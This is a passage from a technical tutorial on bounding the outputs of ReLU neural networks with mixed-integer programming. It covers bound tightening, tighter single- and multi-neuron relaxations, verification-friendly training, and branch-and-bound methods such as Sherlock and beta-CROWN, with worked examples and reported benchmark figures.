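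This difference comes entirely from the first neuron's limits. Widening the second neuron's limits changes nothing in this direction because h₂ has a negative weight in the objective, so only the lower sides of its triangle matter, and those do not depend on l and u. Correcting u₁ to 1 while leaving l₁ at −10 lowers the result from 5.25 to 21/22, about 0.95.

### Four ways to find l and u

The cheapest method is interval arithmetic. Suppose a neuron has weights wⱼ and bias b, and the outputs hⱼ of the previous layer satisfy sⱼ ≤ hⱼ ≤ tⱼ. Write wⱼ⁺ = max(wⱼ, 0) and wⱼ⁻ = min(wⱼ, 0). Then

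l = b + Σⱼ (wⱼ⁺sⱼ + wⱼ⁻tⱼ) and u = b + Σⱼ (wⱼ⁺tⱼ + wⱼ⁻sⱼ).

The upper limit u uses the largest possible input for each positive weight and the smallest for each negative weight. The neuron's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). These two numbers serve as s and t for the next layer, so one pass through the network bounds every neuron.

The limits are exact for the first hidden layer if X is a box, because the inputs can then take their extreme values independently. The inputs to later layers cannot, so the limits there can be loose. For y₁ = h₁ − 2h₂ with h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 1/2], the formula gives the range [−1, 1], but the true range is [0, 1/2]. y₁ could equal 1 only if h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, but h₁ = 1 only at x = 1, where h₂ = 1/2.

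Such errors build up with depth. Subtracting the two formulas gives u − l = Σⱼ |wⱼ|(tⱼ − sⱼ), so the widths compound multiplicatively from layer to layer, as Tsay (2026) points out in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) cites Badilla and colleagues (2023) for the result that interval bounds weaken exponentially with depth, but notes that most studies with mixed-integer programs still use them because they are simple.

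Linear bound propagation, used in CROWN and DeepPoly, keeps track of how neurons depend on one another. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle, and the lower line is h ≥ αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. To bound a neuron from above, we start with its weighted sum of hⱼ and replace each hⱼ by its upper line if the weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear expression in the pre-activations of the previous layer. We substitute their definitions and continue backwards until only the inputs remain. We then maximize the expression over the input box by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if its coefficient is negative.

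For the upper limit on y₁, the substitution gives

y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 1/2) = (1/2 − 2α)x + 1/2 + α.

The largest value is 1 when α = 0 (at x = 1) and 3 when α = 1 (at x = −1). When α = 1/4, the x terms cancel and the limit is 3/4, the same as the LP relaxation gives. CROWN chooses between the slopes 0 and 1 for each neuron. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent, and Sosnin and Tsay note that it gives the same bounds as the LP relaxation once fully converged. A bad slope can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic, as α = 1 does here (3 instead of 1), so it is sensible to compute both and keep the tighter bound.

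The next method, optimisation-based bound tightening, takes more computation. It solves two LPs per neuron, one minimising z and one maximising it, subject to the triangles of the neurons in earlier layers. Later layers don't affect z, so each LP leaves them out, and the LPs grow as the method moves deeper into the network. A faster variant limits each LP to a single layer and takes the previous layer's ranges as given, but this loses the dependencies across layers.

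Replacing the two LPs with two MILPs gives the exact minimum and maximum of z. In the deepest layers, these MILPs are almost as hard as the original problem, but a solver that stops early still returns a proven limit. If the aim is only to find out whether the neuron is stable, the solver can stop as soon as its proven upper limit on z is 0 or less. It can also stop once it has found one input with z > 0 and another with z < 0, because these show that the neuron is unstable.

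| Method | Proven range of y₁ in the running example |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds with the better of slopes 0 and 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | −1/2 to 3/4 |
| Two LPs | −1/2 to 3/4 |
| Two MILPs | 0 to 1/2 |

### How a neuron loses its binary

Suppose the running example has another layer with a neuron ReLU(y₁ − 0.8). Interval arithmetic gives y₁ ≤ 1, so the neuron's pre-activation could be as high as 0.2 and the neuron needs a binary variable. The LP gives y₁ ≤ 0.75, so the pre-activation is at most −0.05. The neuron is therefore always inactive and needs no binary variable. For a neuron ReLU(y₁ − 0.6), the LP only shows that the pre-activation is at most 0.15. The MILP bound y₁ ≤ 0.5 lowers this maximum to −0.1, which proves that this neuron is always inactive too.

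Removing a binary variable halves the number of possible binary assignments. When a neuron is shown to be stable, an exact equation also replaces its triangle relaxation, which narrows the bounds in later layers and may prove more neurons stable. It therefore helps to process the layers in order, finishing each before starting the next.

The faster methods also reduce the number of neurons that need the slower ones. If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron is stable, no LP is needed, and if an LP shows it, no MILP is needed. MIPVerify, the 2017 verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, used this sort of preprocessing, which *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) credits with reducing the search space by one or more orders of magnitude.

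Tightening the bounds cannot make a neuron stable if it is active for some inputs in X and inactive for others. The only way to make it stable is to shrink X, for instance by splitting the input box into smaller boxes and treating each separately.

### What tighter bounds cost and save

Sosnin and Tsay measured the trade-off on networks that control a linear system with four state variables and two control inputs. They trained the networks to imitate model predictive control, which chooses each control action by solving an optimisation problem over a forecast of the system. The support-function problem was to find how far the state can extend in a randomly chosen direction after four time steps, given a set of starting states. Because the system is linear, each time step acts as one more affine layer, so the four steps form a single deep network that contains the controller four times.

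They used 100 controllers with six layers of ten neurons and gave the solver Gurobi up to an hour for each problem. The relaxation gap in the table is the distance between the optimum of the LP relaxation and the true maximum. The solving times are averages over the problems Gurobi finished with every kind of bound.

| Source of the bounds | Relaxation gap | Time to find the bounds | Time to solve one direction | Problems solved |
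|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 2,217,424% | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
| CROWN | 463,992% | 1.4 s | 933 s | 73 |
| One layer at a time | 66,960% | 1.7 s | 809 s | 76 |
| α-CROWN, 20 iterations | 8,302% | 65 s | 572 s | 82 |
| LPs | 5,016% | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| MILPs | 40% | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

For a single direction, LP bounds are the best choice, with a total of about 432 seconds against 1,132 for MILP bounds. But l and u depend only on the network and X, so one set of bounds serves every direction in the template. For three directions, LP bounds take about 1,279 seconds in total and MILP bounds about 1,143, and each further direction widens the difference by about seven minutes. A bounded enclosure in four dimensions needs at least five directions, so on these averages the exact MILP bounds are the better choice for a complete enclosure of the deep networks. The comparison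 probably understates their advantage, because it leaves out the harder problems that the solver could not finish with weaker bounds.

Exact bounds also include the exact range of each state variable after every step, which is given by the support-function values for the directions along the axes. If a box is enough to show that the controller is safe, there are no further MILPs to solve. In a separate comparison over three time steps, only the exact bounds shrank from one step to the next, as they should when a controller steers the system back to its target. All the other bounds grew exponentially, although the tighter ones grew much more slowly than interval bounds.

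How much tighter bounds help depends mostly on the network's depth. For 100 controllers with a single layer of 60 neurons, Gurobi solved every problem with interval bounds, in an average of 63 seconds. LP bounds took 3.6 seconds to compute and reduced the average solving time to 44 seconds. MILP bounds took 431 seconds to compute and reduced it to 7.8 seconds, so they save time overall compared with LP bounds only when there are at least twelve directions to solve.

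Tightening the bounds also helps less when the network is not the hard part of the program. Sosnin and Tsay computed the largest difference between each network and the controller it imitates, so their MILP also had to include the controller's optimality conditions. For the deep networks, exact bounds reduced the average solving time only from 1,238 to 885 seconds. They attribute the limited reduction to the controller's part of the program, which bounds on neurons do not improve.

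### Why exact limits still leave a gap

In the running example, the relaxation gives 0.75 even though l and u are exact. At its optimum, x = 1/2, h₁ = 3/4 and h₂ = 0. The first triangle allows h₁ = 3/4 because the point (z₁, h₁) = (1/2, 3/4) is a mixture of the two ends of the first ReLU's graph, with weight 1/4 on x = −1 and weight 3/4 on x = 1. The same mixture would give h₂ = (3/4)(1/2) = 3/8, but the second triangle also allows h₂ = 0 at x = 1/2. The relaxation does not require the two neurons to use the same mixture of inputs.

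A second source of looseness appears when a neuron has several inputs, as nearly all do, because the triangle depends on those inputs only through their weighted sum z. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give an example with z = v₁ + v₂ − 3/2, where v₁ and v₂ range over [0, 1], so z ranges from l = −3/2 to u = 1/2. At v = (1, 0), z is −1/2 and the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any h up to 1/4. Any convex relaxation must allow h = 1/4 at v = (1/2, 1/2), where z is also −1/2, because this point is halfway between (0, 0), with output 0, and (1, 1), with output 1/2. It need not allow that value at (1, 0), which is a corner of the input box and therefore not a mixture of other points in the box.

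With more inputs, the error can grow without limit. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up n inputs, each between −γ and γ, with n even. If half of the inputs equal γ and the other half −γ, then z = 0 and the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows nγ/2. For 100 inputs between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows an output of 50 at a corner where a perfect relaxation would allow only 0.

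### Tighter inequalities for one neuron

One remedy for a neuron with several inputs is to add variables. Let v be the vector of its inputs, which range over a box. We split it into v = v⁰ + v¹, where v¹ must lie in the box scaled by a, and v⁰ in the box scaled by 1 − a. When a = 1, v¹ = v and v⁰ = 0, and when a = 0, v¹ = 0 and v⁰ = v. The output is h = w·v¹ + b·a. Two further constraints require the active part to have a nonnegative pre-activation, w·v¹ + b·a ≥ 0, and the inactive part a nonpositive one, w·v⁰ + b(1 − a) ≤ 0.

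Anderson and colleagues describe this as an ideal formulation, which means that the binary variable is already 0 or 1 at every corner of its LP relaxation. No relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter. However, the formulation needs a copy of all the inputs for every neuron. For a network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 100 neurons, these copies raise the number of real variables for inputs and hidden outputs from 1,384 in the ordinary encoding to 129,784. Anderson and colleagues also report folklore among specialists that such formulations tend to solve more slowly than their tightness suggests.

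Their main result for ReLU networks is an ideal formulation without the copies. We can derive its inequalities by asking how large h can be for given v and a. Let pⱼ and qⱼ be the smallest and largest values of wⱼvⱼ over the box. Since v¹ lies in the scaled box, wⱼvⱼ¹ is at most qⱼa. Since v⁰ lies in its own scaled box, wⱼvⱼ⁰ is at least pⱼ(1 − a), so wⱼvⱼ¹ is also at most wⱼvⱼ − pⱼ(1 − a). Adding up the smaller limit for each input gives

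h ≤ b·a + Σⱼ min( wⱼvⱼ − pⱼ(1 − a), qⱼa ).

A minimum is not linear, but with n inputs the condition is equivalent to 2ⁿ linear inequalities, one for each way of choosing one of the two terms for every input. Choosing the first term every time gives h ≤ z − l(1 − a), and choosing the second every time gives h ≤ u·a, where l and u are the limits from interval arithmetic. The ordinary encoding therefore contains only these two of the 2ⁿ inequalities.

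Each neuron has 2ⁿ inequalities, too many to give a solver, but the solver only needs the ones that its current solution violates. Given values of v, a and h from the relaxation, we take the smaller of the two terms for each input and add them up. If h exceeds the total, these terms give the most violated inequality, which the solver adds before solving the relaxation again. Otherwise, h satisfies all 2ⁿ inequalities. The check takes n comparisons, so Anderson and colleagues can separate over the whole family in time proportional to n.

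In their example with v = (1, 0), h = 1/4 and a = 1/2, the terms for v₁ are 1 and 1/2, and those for v₂ are 0 and 1/2. Adding the smaller term of each pair, 1/2 and 0, to b·a = −3/4 gives −1/4. This is less than h, so the point violates the corresponding inequality, h ≤ v₂ − a/2. When v₂ = 0, this inequality allows only a = 0 and h = 0, the correct values. Anderson and colleagues report that a few rounds of adding violated inequalities can reduce Gurobi's solving time by orders of magnitude on robustness problems for networks that classify handwritten digits.

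Partition-based formulations, introduced by Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues in 2021, lie between the two extremes. They split the weighted sum into P groups of inputs and apply the formulation with copies to the group totals instead of the individual inputs. The relaxation is as loose as in the ordinary encoding when P = 1 and ideal when P equals the number of inputs. Sosnin and Tsay use these formulations to tighten bounds.

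In the experiment with deep controllers, using four groups in the LPs instead of the ordinary encoding reduced the relaxation gap from 5,016% to 3,134% and the solving time from 423 to 272 seconds, and raised the number of problems solved from 86 to 96. Finding the bounds took 85 seconds instead of 9.4. For up to three directions, four groups take the least total time of any option in the experiment, but with four or more directions, MILP bounds take less. Two groups gave a gap of 4,168% and a solving time of 345 seconds, but solved no more problems than the ordinary encoding.

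### Inequalities that join several neurons

None of this helps in the running example. Both of its neurons have only one input, for which the triangle is already ideal, and the remaining gap arises between the neurons. An inequality that contains both outputs can close it:

3h₁ ≤ x + 2h₂ + 1.

This holds on the whole network. For x ≤ 0 both outputs are 0, and the inequality says 0 ≤ x + 1. For x between 0 and 1/2 it says 3x ≤ x + 1, which is true up to x = 1/2. For larger x, where h₂ = x − 1/2, the two sides are equal. The relaxation's point x = 1/2, h₁ = 3/4, h₂ = 0 violates it, since 9/4 is more than 3/2. Adding the inequality gives

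h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/3 − (4/3)h₂,

and with h₂ ≥ max(0, x − 1/2) the right side is at most 1/2. The relaxation now gives the exact support-function value without any binary.

Such inequalities are hard to find in a network with hundreds of neurons because the number of possible groups is enormous. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) describe existing methods as a choice between fast single-neuron relaxations that may be too loose and multi-neuron relaxations that require too much computation when applied to every neuron. They compute joint inequalities only for a small set of neurons and keep single-neuron lines with adjustable slopes for the rest. They choose the set with heuristics that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to branch on, since these identify neurons whose relaxation is poor.

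They built this into Marabou, a verifier that splits problems into cases and solves each with linear arithmetic. On robustness problems for fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, the new version solved 49% more problems than the basic one and took 17% less time. Those figures apply to one tool and one type of network, and a MILP solver that adds its own cutting planes might gain less.

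### Binaries that the direction makes unnecessary

Stable neurons need no binary. Xu and colleagues show that, depending on the objective, some unstable neurons don't need one either. Consider a neuron in the last hidden layer. Its output h appears only in d·y, with some weight c. If c is negative, maximising d·y makes h as small as the constraints allow. Since h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, that value is max(0, z), which is exactly the ReLU, so the upper limits on h and the binary are unnecessary. If c is positive, maximising d·y makes h as large as the constraints allow, and without a binary the solution can lie on the upper side of the triangle.

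In the running example with d = (1, 0), h₂ has weight −2, so the program requires only one binary variable, a₁. With d = (1, −2), the objective is −h₁ − 2h₂. Both weights are negative, so a plain LP gives the exact answer, 0. Which variables must be integers therefore depends on d.

A neuron with c < 0 in direction d has c > 0 in direction −d. When we compute both ends of an output's range, each unstable neuron in the last hidden layer needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems, which is the 50% reduction that Xu and colleagues report for that layer. They also argue that intermediate layers allow no such reduction unless P = NP, that is, unless a large class of problems that seem hard has fast algorithms. Their claim is about networks in general. If increasing an intermediate neuron's output can never increase d·y in a particular network, the argument for the last layer applies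 to that neuron too.

Xu and colleagues tested the encoding on ten image classifiers with 250 to 1,800 hidden neurons, using 100 images per classifier and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. Compared with the standard MILP, the encoding reduced the average time by 1.8% to 23.5% when images that reached the limit were included, and by 10.0% to 34.4% when they were excluded. It solved one to six more images per network. The gain is modest because the other hidden layers keep all their binary variables.

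The full verifier, LayerABS, combines the encoding with staged tightening. It first uses linear bounds for the whole network. If these are inconclusive, it encodes the last two layers exactly and keeps linear bounds for the earlier ones. If that is also inconclusive, it encodes the whole network exactly. It also treats each intermediate layer as if it were the last one, so the reduction in binary variables applies to every bound it computes.

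On a digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, MIPVerify timed out on 34 of 100 images and took 925 seconds on average, while LayerABS timed out on 17 and took 440 seconds. With the standard encoding put back, LayerABS still timed out on 17 images and took 465 seconds on average. Nearly all of the improvement over MIPVerify on this network therefore comes from the staged tightening rather than from omitting binary variables.

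### Training networks with tighter relaxations

All of these methods take the network as given, but whoever trains the network can also make it easier to analyse. Training minimises a measure of prediction error using its gradient, and one can add to this measure a penalty for properties that slow down the MILP. The interval formulas for l and u consist of sums, products and max(0, ·), so a training program can differentiate them with respect to the weights, as it does the network itself.

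Tsay tests three such penalties. The width penalty is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons. The stability penalty is the average distance to stability, which is the smaller of −l and u for an unstable neuron and 0 for a stable one. The relaxation penalty is the distance between the network's output at a training point and the output that the LP relaxation allows there. Computing it requires solving an LP during each training step.

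The test networks approximate standard mathematical functions with many local minima. The task is to minimize each network's single output over a box, and this minimum equals −ρ(−1). The results below are for networks with two inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons, trained on the Ackley function with each penalty at its weakest setting. The solver's time limit was 1,800 seconds.

| Penalty during training | Unstable neurons (of 125) | Relaxation gap | Solving time |
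|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 s |
| Width | 99 | 8.5 | 470 s |
| Stability | 101 | 12.7 | 492 s |
| Relaxation | 125 | 0.02 | 592 s |
| Width and relaxation | 100 | 0.00 | 2.5 s |

The relaxation penalty almost eliminates the gap but leaves every neuron unstable, so the solver still has 125 binary variables to branch on. The width penalty removes about a fifth of the binary variables and leaves a noticeable gap. Using both penalties reduces the solve time to a few seconds. An older stability penalty by Xiao and colleagues, which had sped up the verification of image classifiers, barely changes the number of unstable neurons here, and the solver still runs out of time.

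At this setting the combined penalty did not make the networks less accurate. Their error on new data, averaged over three test functions, was 0.89 times that of networks trained without a penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy. At a hundred times the strength, the MILP took about a hundredth of a second to solve, but the error was 43 times as large, so the network being minimised no longer resembled the intended function. Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and solving time. Even at the weakest setting, penalising the absolute values of the weights multiplied the error of these deep networks by 33 on average, and the MILP for the Ackley function still took about 1,300 seconds.

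The combined penalty also increased the training time of the deep networks roughly tenfold, from under two minutes to about 18. This is a minor drawback if the network will appear in many MILPs, for example one for each direction of a template.

The benefit depends on the input box for which the training program computed l and u. A neuron that is stable on that box may become unstable on a larger one, so anyone using this method should choose X before training. The networks in these experiments had few inputs and at most 250 hidden neurons, and solving an LP in every training step would take more computation for much larger networks.

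## Solving the maximisation in one direction

In the running example, the LP relaxation gives the bound y₁ ≤ 0.75, but the true maximum is 0.5. MILP solvers close such gaps with branch and bound. They split the problem into cases by fixing binary variables, compute an upper bound for each case from its LP relaxation, and discard every case whose bound is no higher than the best value found so far.

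### Branch and bound on the running example

In direction (1, 0), the relaxation has its optimum at x = 1/2, h₁ = 3/4 and h₂ = 0. The inequalities h₁ ≤ a₁ and h₁ ≤ z₁ + (1 − a₁) then force a₁ = 3/4, but a₁ must be 0 or 1. The network's actual output at x = 1/2 is y₁ = 1/2, which becomes the first incumbent, the best feasible solution so far. Before any branching, ρ(1, 0) therefore lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

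The solver now branches on a₁ and solves one LP for each value.

| Subproblem | What the fixed binary implies | LP bound on y₁ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | – | 0.75 | a₁ is fractional, so branch on it |
| a₁ = 1 | h₁ = x and x ≥ 0 | 0.5 | equals the incumbent, so nothing better is left here |
| a₁ = 0 | h₁ = 0 and x ≤ 0 | 0 | below the incumbent, so discard |

No open subproblem remains, so the maximum is 0.5. The search never had to fix a₂. In a network with s unstable neurons, discarding a branch after fixing one binary variable removes 2ˢ⁻¹ activation patterns.

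The number of LPs depends on which binary the solver branches on first. If it had started with a₂, both branches would have kept the bound 0.75, because fixing a₂ does not tighten the upper side of the first neuron's triangle. The solver would then have had to branch on a₁ in each of them, solving seven LPs in total instead of three. Recomputing the neuron bounds inside the branch a₂ = 1 would help, since x ≥ 1/2 makes the first neuron stable there. *Learning to Split* (2025) shows the same effect in a small network where splitting one neuron settles a whole branch and splitting another settles nothing.

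Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, give the general procedure and show that several earlier verification methods are special cases of it. Written for a maximisation, it repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list of open ones and split it.
2. For each part, compute an upper bound from a relaxation and a lower bound from an actual input.
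3. If the lower bound beats the incumbent, replace the incumbent and discard all open subproblems that can no longer beat it.
4. Keep the new parts whose upper bound exceeds the incumbent.
5. Stop when the largest remaining upper bound is within a chosen tolerance of the incumbent.

A search that branches on the binaries always terminates, because there are finitely many of them and the LP is exact once all are fixed. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes a method that always takes the subproblem with the weakest bound. This is a natural choice because the overall bound cannot improve until the solver has processed that subproblem.

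Commercial solvers also add cuts, which are inequalities that remove the current fractional solution but keep every solution with 0/1 values. After each LP, the solver can either branch or add a cut. In the running example, the joint inequality 3h₁ ≤ x + 2h₂ + 1 is a cut that lowers the root bound to 0.5. This equals the incumbent, so the search ends without branching.

### Which number bounds the outputs

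At any moment the solver holds two numbers. The incumbent value L is the value of d·y at a real input. The dual bound U is the larger of L and the highest LP bound among the open subproblems. Throughout the search,

L ≤ ρ(d) ≤ U.

The left inequality holds because the network attains L. For the right inequality, the activation pattern of any input in X belongs either to an open subproblem, whose LP bound is at least the value at that input, or to one that the solver has closed. The solver closes a subproblem only after proving that no input in it gives a higher value than the incumbent, and the incumbent's value never decreases. Therefore, no input can give a value above U.

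The enclosure must use the upper bound U, which is valid even if the solver stops after one LP. The lower bound L, like a bound from sampling, may be below the true maximum, so using it could exclude outputs that the network can produce.

Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, measured how far an inner estimate can fall short of the true maximum. They ran three gradient-based searches on problems they had already solved with exact solvers. The searches had median times between 0.13 and 0.35 seconds, and many came close to the true maximum, but on some problems they fell well short. Such methods are a good way to raise L, but they cannot provide U, because a search's output does not show whether it is close to the true maximum.

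Solvers report progress as the relative gap, (U − L)/|L|. At the root of the running example, it is (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 50%. By default, Gurobi reports a solution as optimal once the gap is below 0.01%, so the objective value it returns can be slightly below ρ(d). With an incumbent of 100, for example, the true maximum could be as high as 100.01. Code that builds an enclosure should therefore use the solver's bound (ObjBound in Gurobi) rather than its objective value (ObjVal).

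The relative gap can be misleading when ρ(d) is near zero. If L = 0.001 and U = 0.011, the relative gap is 1,000%, although U is at most 0.01 too high. When d has length 1, the difference U − L is more informative, because the face of P lies at most that far outside its exact position.

A time limit therefore makes the enclosure looser but never wrong. If the solver stops at the root in direction (1, 0), the enclosure gets the half-space y₁ ≤ 0.75 instead of y₁ ≤ 0.5, and the other half-spaces stay the same. Whether the looser enclosure is good enough depends on the question. Strong and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose most extreme steering angle is known only to lie between −40 and 80 degrees, which is probably too wide a range to guarantee anything about the car.

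### Sherlock: local search and a MILP in turn

A solver can discard more subproblems if it finds a good incumbent early. General MILP solvers do not exploit the fact that the constraints describe a continuous function whose gradient is easy to compute. Sherlock, the 2018 tool of Dutta and colleagues, uses this gradient to find good inputs and calls the MILP solver only to escape local maxima or to prove that nothing better exists. For a direction d and a tolerance δ > 0, it works as follows.

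1. Pick a random input x in X and run the network on it.
2. Improve x by local search, which gives an input x̂ with value û = d·f(x̂).
3. Ask the MILP solver for any input with d·f(x) ≥ û + δ. The solver stops as soon as it finds one.
4. If it finds one, return to step 2 from that input. If it proves that there is none, output û + δ.

The local search can use gradient ascent, but a ReLU network allows longer steps. On the polytope of inputs that share the current input's activation pattern, d·f has a constant gradient p. Maximising p·x over the intersection of this polytope with X is therefore an LP, and solving it finds the best input in the region in one step. This input usually lies on the region's boundary, so Sherlock perturbs it slightly to enter a neighbouring region and repeats the step. It stops when the improvement or the step becomes too small, or after a set number of steps.

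In the running example with d = (1, 0) and δ = 0.05, local search starts at x = −1/2. Both neurons are inactive there, so the gradient is 0 and the search is stuck at y₁ = 0. The MILP solver then looks for an input with y₁ ≥ 0.05. Suppose it returns x = 0.9, where y₁ = 0.1. Both neurons are active for x between 1/2 and 1, where y₁ = 1 − x, so one LP moves the input to x = 1/2 and raises y₁ to 0.5. The solver next looks for an input with y₁ ≥ 0.55. The root relaxation allows 0.75, so the solver has to branch before it finds that no such input exists. Sherlock then outputs 0.55.

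The procedure always terminates. Let u₀ be the value at the first random input. Each time the MILP solver finds an input, the value rises by at least δ, and local search never lowers it. After k such successes, the value is at least u₀ + kδ. It cannot exceed ρ(d), so k ≤ (ρ(d) − u₀)/δ. The solver must therefore eventually fail to find an input, and Sherlock then stops.

The output, û + δ, is also accurate to within δ. When the last call is infeasible, no input reaches û + δ, so ρ(d) < û + δ. The network attains û, so û ≤ ρ(d) and the output is at most ρ(d) + δ. The guarantee holds only if the solver finishes proving infeasibility. If it runs out of time in step 3, û + δ is only a guess, and the safe choice is the solver's current dual bound.

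Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock on 16 networks with 100 to 6,845 neurons and δ = 0.05. Some approximated known functions, and others represented several time steps of a controller and the system it controls. They compared Sherlock with the "monolithic" approach, which gives Gurobi the whole MILP at once. The times below are CPU times summed over all cores, for four of the five largest networks.

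| Neurons | Layers | Sherlock, 1 core | Monolithic, 1 core | Sherlock, 23 cores | Monolithic, 23 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,292 | 14 | 8 min | 1 h 1 min | 24 min | 3 h 46 min |
| 3,057 | 19 | 1 h 7 min | 15 h 1 min | 4 h 10 min | 61 h 8 min |
| 3,822 | 24 | 5 h 57 min | timeout | 72 h 39 min | 111 h 35 min |
| 6,845 | 127 | 3 min 27 s | timeout | 2 min 51 s | timeout |

On one core, Sherlock was faster on the six networks with more than 1,000 neurons. The monolithic solver was faster on the smaller ones, though both approaches took little time there. This is consistent with the trade-off in local search, which takes time itself and reduces the total only if the better incumbent avoids enough LPs in the tree. On 23 cores, Sherlock used less CPU time on all networks but one, yet it explored fewer subproblems on only 7 of the 16. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to parallel search,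 in which threads may explore subproblems that prove unnecessary.

The largest network was one of the easiest to solve. The first local search happened to find the global maximum, and the root relaxation was tight enough to certify it, so the search tree had only one node. The monolithic solver could use the same relaxation but timed out.

The comparison also included Reluplex, a 2017 verifier that extends the simplex method for LPs with rules for ReLUs. Reluplex only had to confirm the ranges that Sherlock had computed. It did so for six networks, more slowly than either of the other approaches, and stopped with an internal error on the other ten. These timings are now out of date. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have together made MILP solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

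### Branching on neurons with fast bounds

Branch and bound can use any method that gives a valid upper bound for a subproblem, not just an LP solver. A looser bound can be worthwhile if it takes much less time to compute. Linear bound propagation is a natural candidate because it consists of matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly and for many subproblems at once. In its basic form, however, it does not use the inequality z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0 that a branch adds.

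Consider the branch a₂ = 0 of the running example, in which x ≤ 1/2 and h₂ = 0. Replacing h₁ by its upper line gives y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Maximising this over the whole input range from −1 to 1 gives 1, at an input that does not belong to the branch. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this problem with multipliers. On the branch, 1/2 − x is never negative, so adding β(1/2 − x) with any β ≥ 0 keeps the inequality valid:

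y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(1/2 − x) = (1/2 − β)x + (1 + β)/2.

Maximising over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 gives 1 for β = 0, 3/4 for β = 1/2 and 3/2 for β = 1. The tightest of these bounds, 3/4, equals the branch's LP bound. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron bounds, the best multipliers and slopes always give the optimum of the LP with all the branch's inequalities. They search for good multipliers and slopes by gradient steps and can stop at any point, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound.

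Multipliers also detect branches that contain no inputs. The pattern a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1 would require both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1/2. In this branch y₁ = −2(x − 1/2) = 1 − 2x. Adding β₁(−x) and β₂(x − 1/2) with β₂ = β₁ + 2 makes the x terms cancel and leaves

y₁ ≤ −β₁/2.

Since β₁ has no upper limit, the bound can be made arbitrarily low, and the verifier can discard the branch once the bound drops below the incumbent. Without multipliers, bound propagation does not detect such contradictions, and the search may fail to reach an answer even after splitting every unstable neuron, unless it also calls an LP solver.

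Wang and colleagues compared the method with earlier verifiers on robustness problems for networks that classify small colour photographs. The averages below are for 100 problems on one network, with a one-hour time limit. The figures for the LP-based method come from its developers, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Bounds | Rule for choosing the neuron | Average time | Average number of branches | Timeouts |
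|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP solver | BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN | FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The LP-based method took about 2.3 seconds per branch, and β-CROWN with the FSB rule took about 0.6 milliseconds. With the faster bounds, the search can explore hundreds of times as many branches and still finish sooner.

The choice of neuron matters here too. BaBSR estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound, using one quick calculation. FSB computes the bounds for the few most promising candidates, which roughly halved the average time. This is a reduced form of strong branching, in which a solver tests the possible splits before choosing one. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching with less computation, and *Learning to Split* trained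 a splitting rule with reinforcement learning.

MILP and fast bounds can also be combined. For some small, fully connected digit classifiers, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget computing neuron bounds by MILP before starting branch and bound, and found that these tighter bounds helped.

### Splitting the input box

A solver can also cut the input box in two along one of its axes instead of splitting neurons. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out that both parts are still boxes, so the same bounding code works on them without extra constraints. Smaller boxes also give narrower neuron bounds, which make more neurons stable. In the running example, cutting at x = 0 is enough. The output is constant on the left half. On the right half, the first neuron is always active and the relaxation gives exactly 0.5.

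Splitting the input box becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving every side once produces 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image with 784 pixels. Box splitting therefore suits controllers with a few state variables. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only neurons, and describes this as far more efficient for high-dimensional inputs. Box splitting also generally finds the maximum only to within a tolerance, because the boundary between two activation regions usually runs at an angle to the axes, so smaller boxes approximate it more closely but never match it.

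Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, removes parts of the box that need no further work. Suppose the aim is to prove y₁ ≤ 0.6 in the running example. The linear bound y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 does not prove this for the whole range, but it does prove it for every x up to 0.2. The verifier can therefore shrink the range from [−1, 1] to [0.2, 1]. There the first neuron is stable, and linear bounds with slope 1/2 for the second give

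y₁ ≤ x − (x − 1/2) = 1/2,

which completes the proof without any splitting. In a maximisation, the incumbent can take the place of the threshold 0.6, because inputs that provably cannot beat it are irrelevant.

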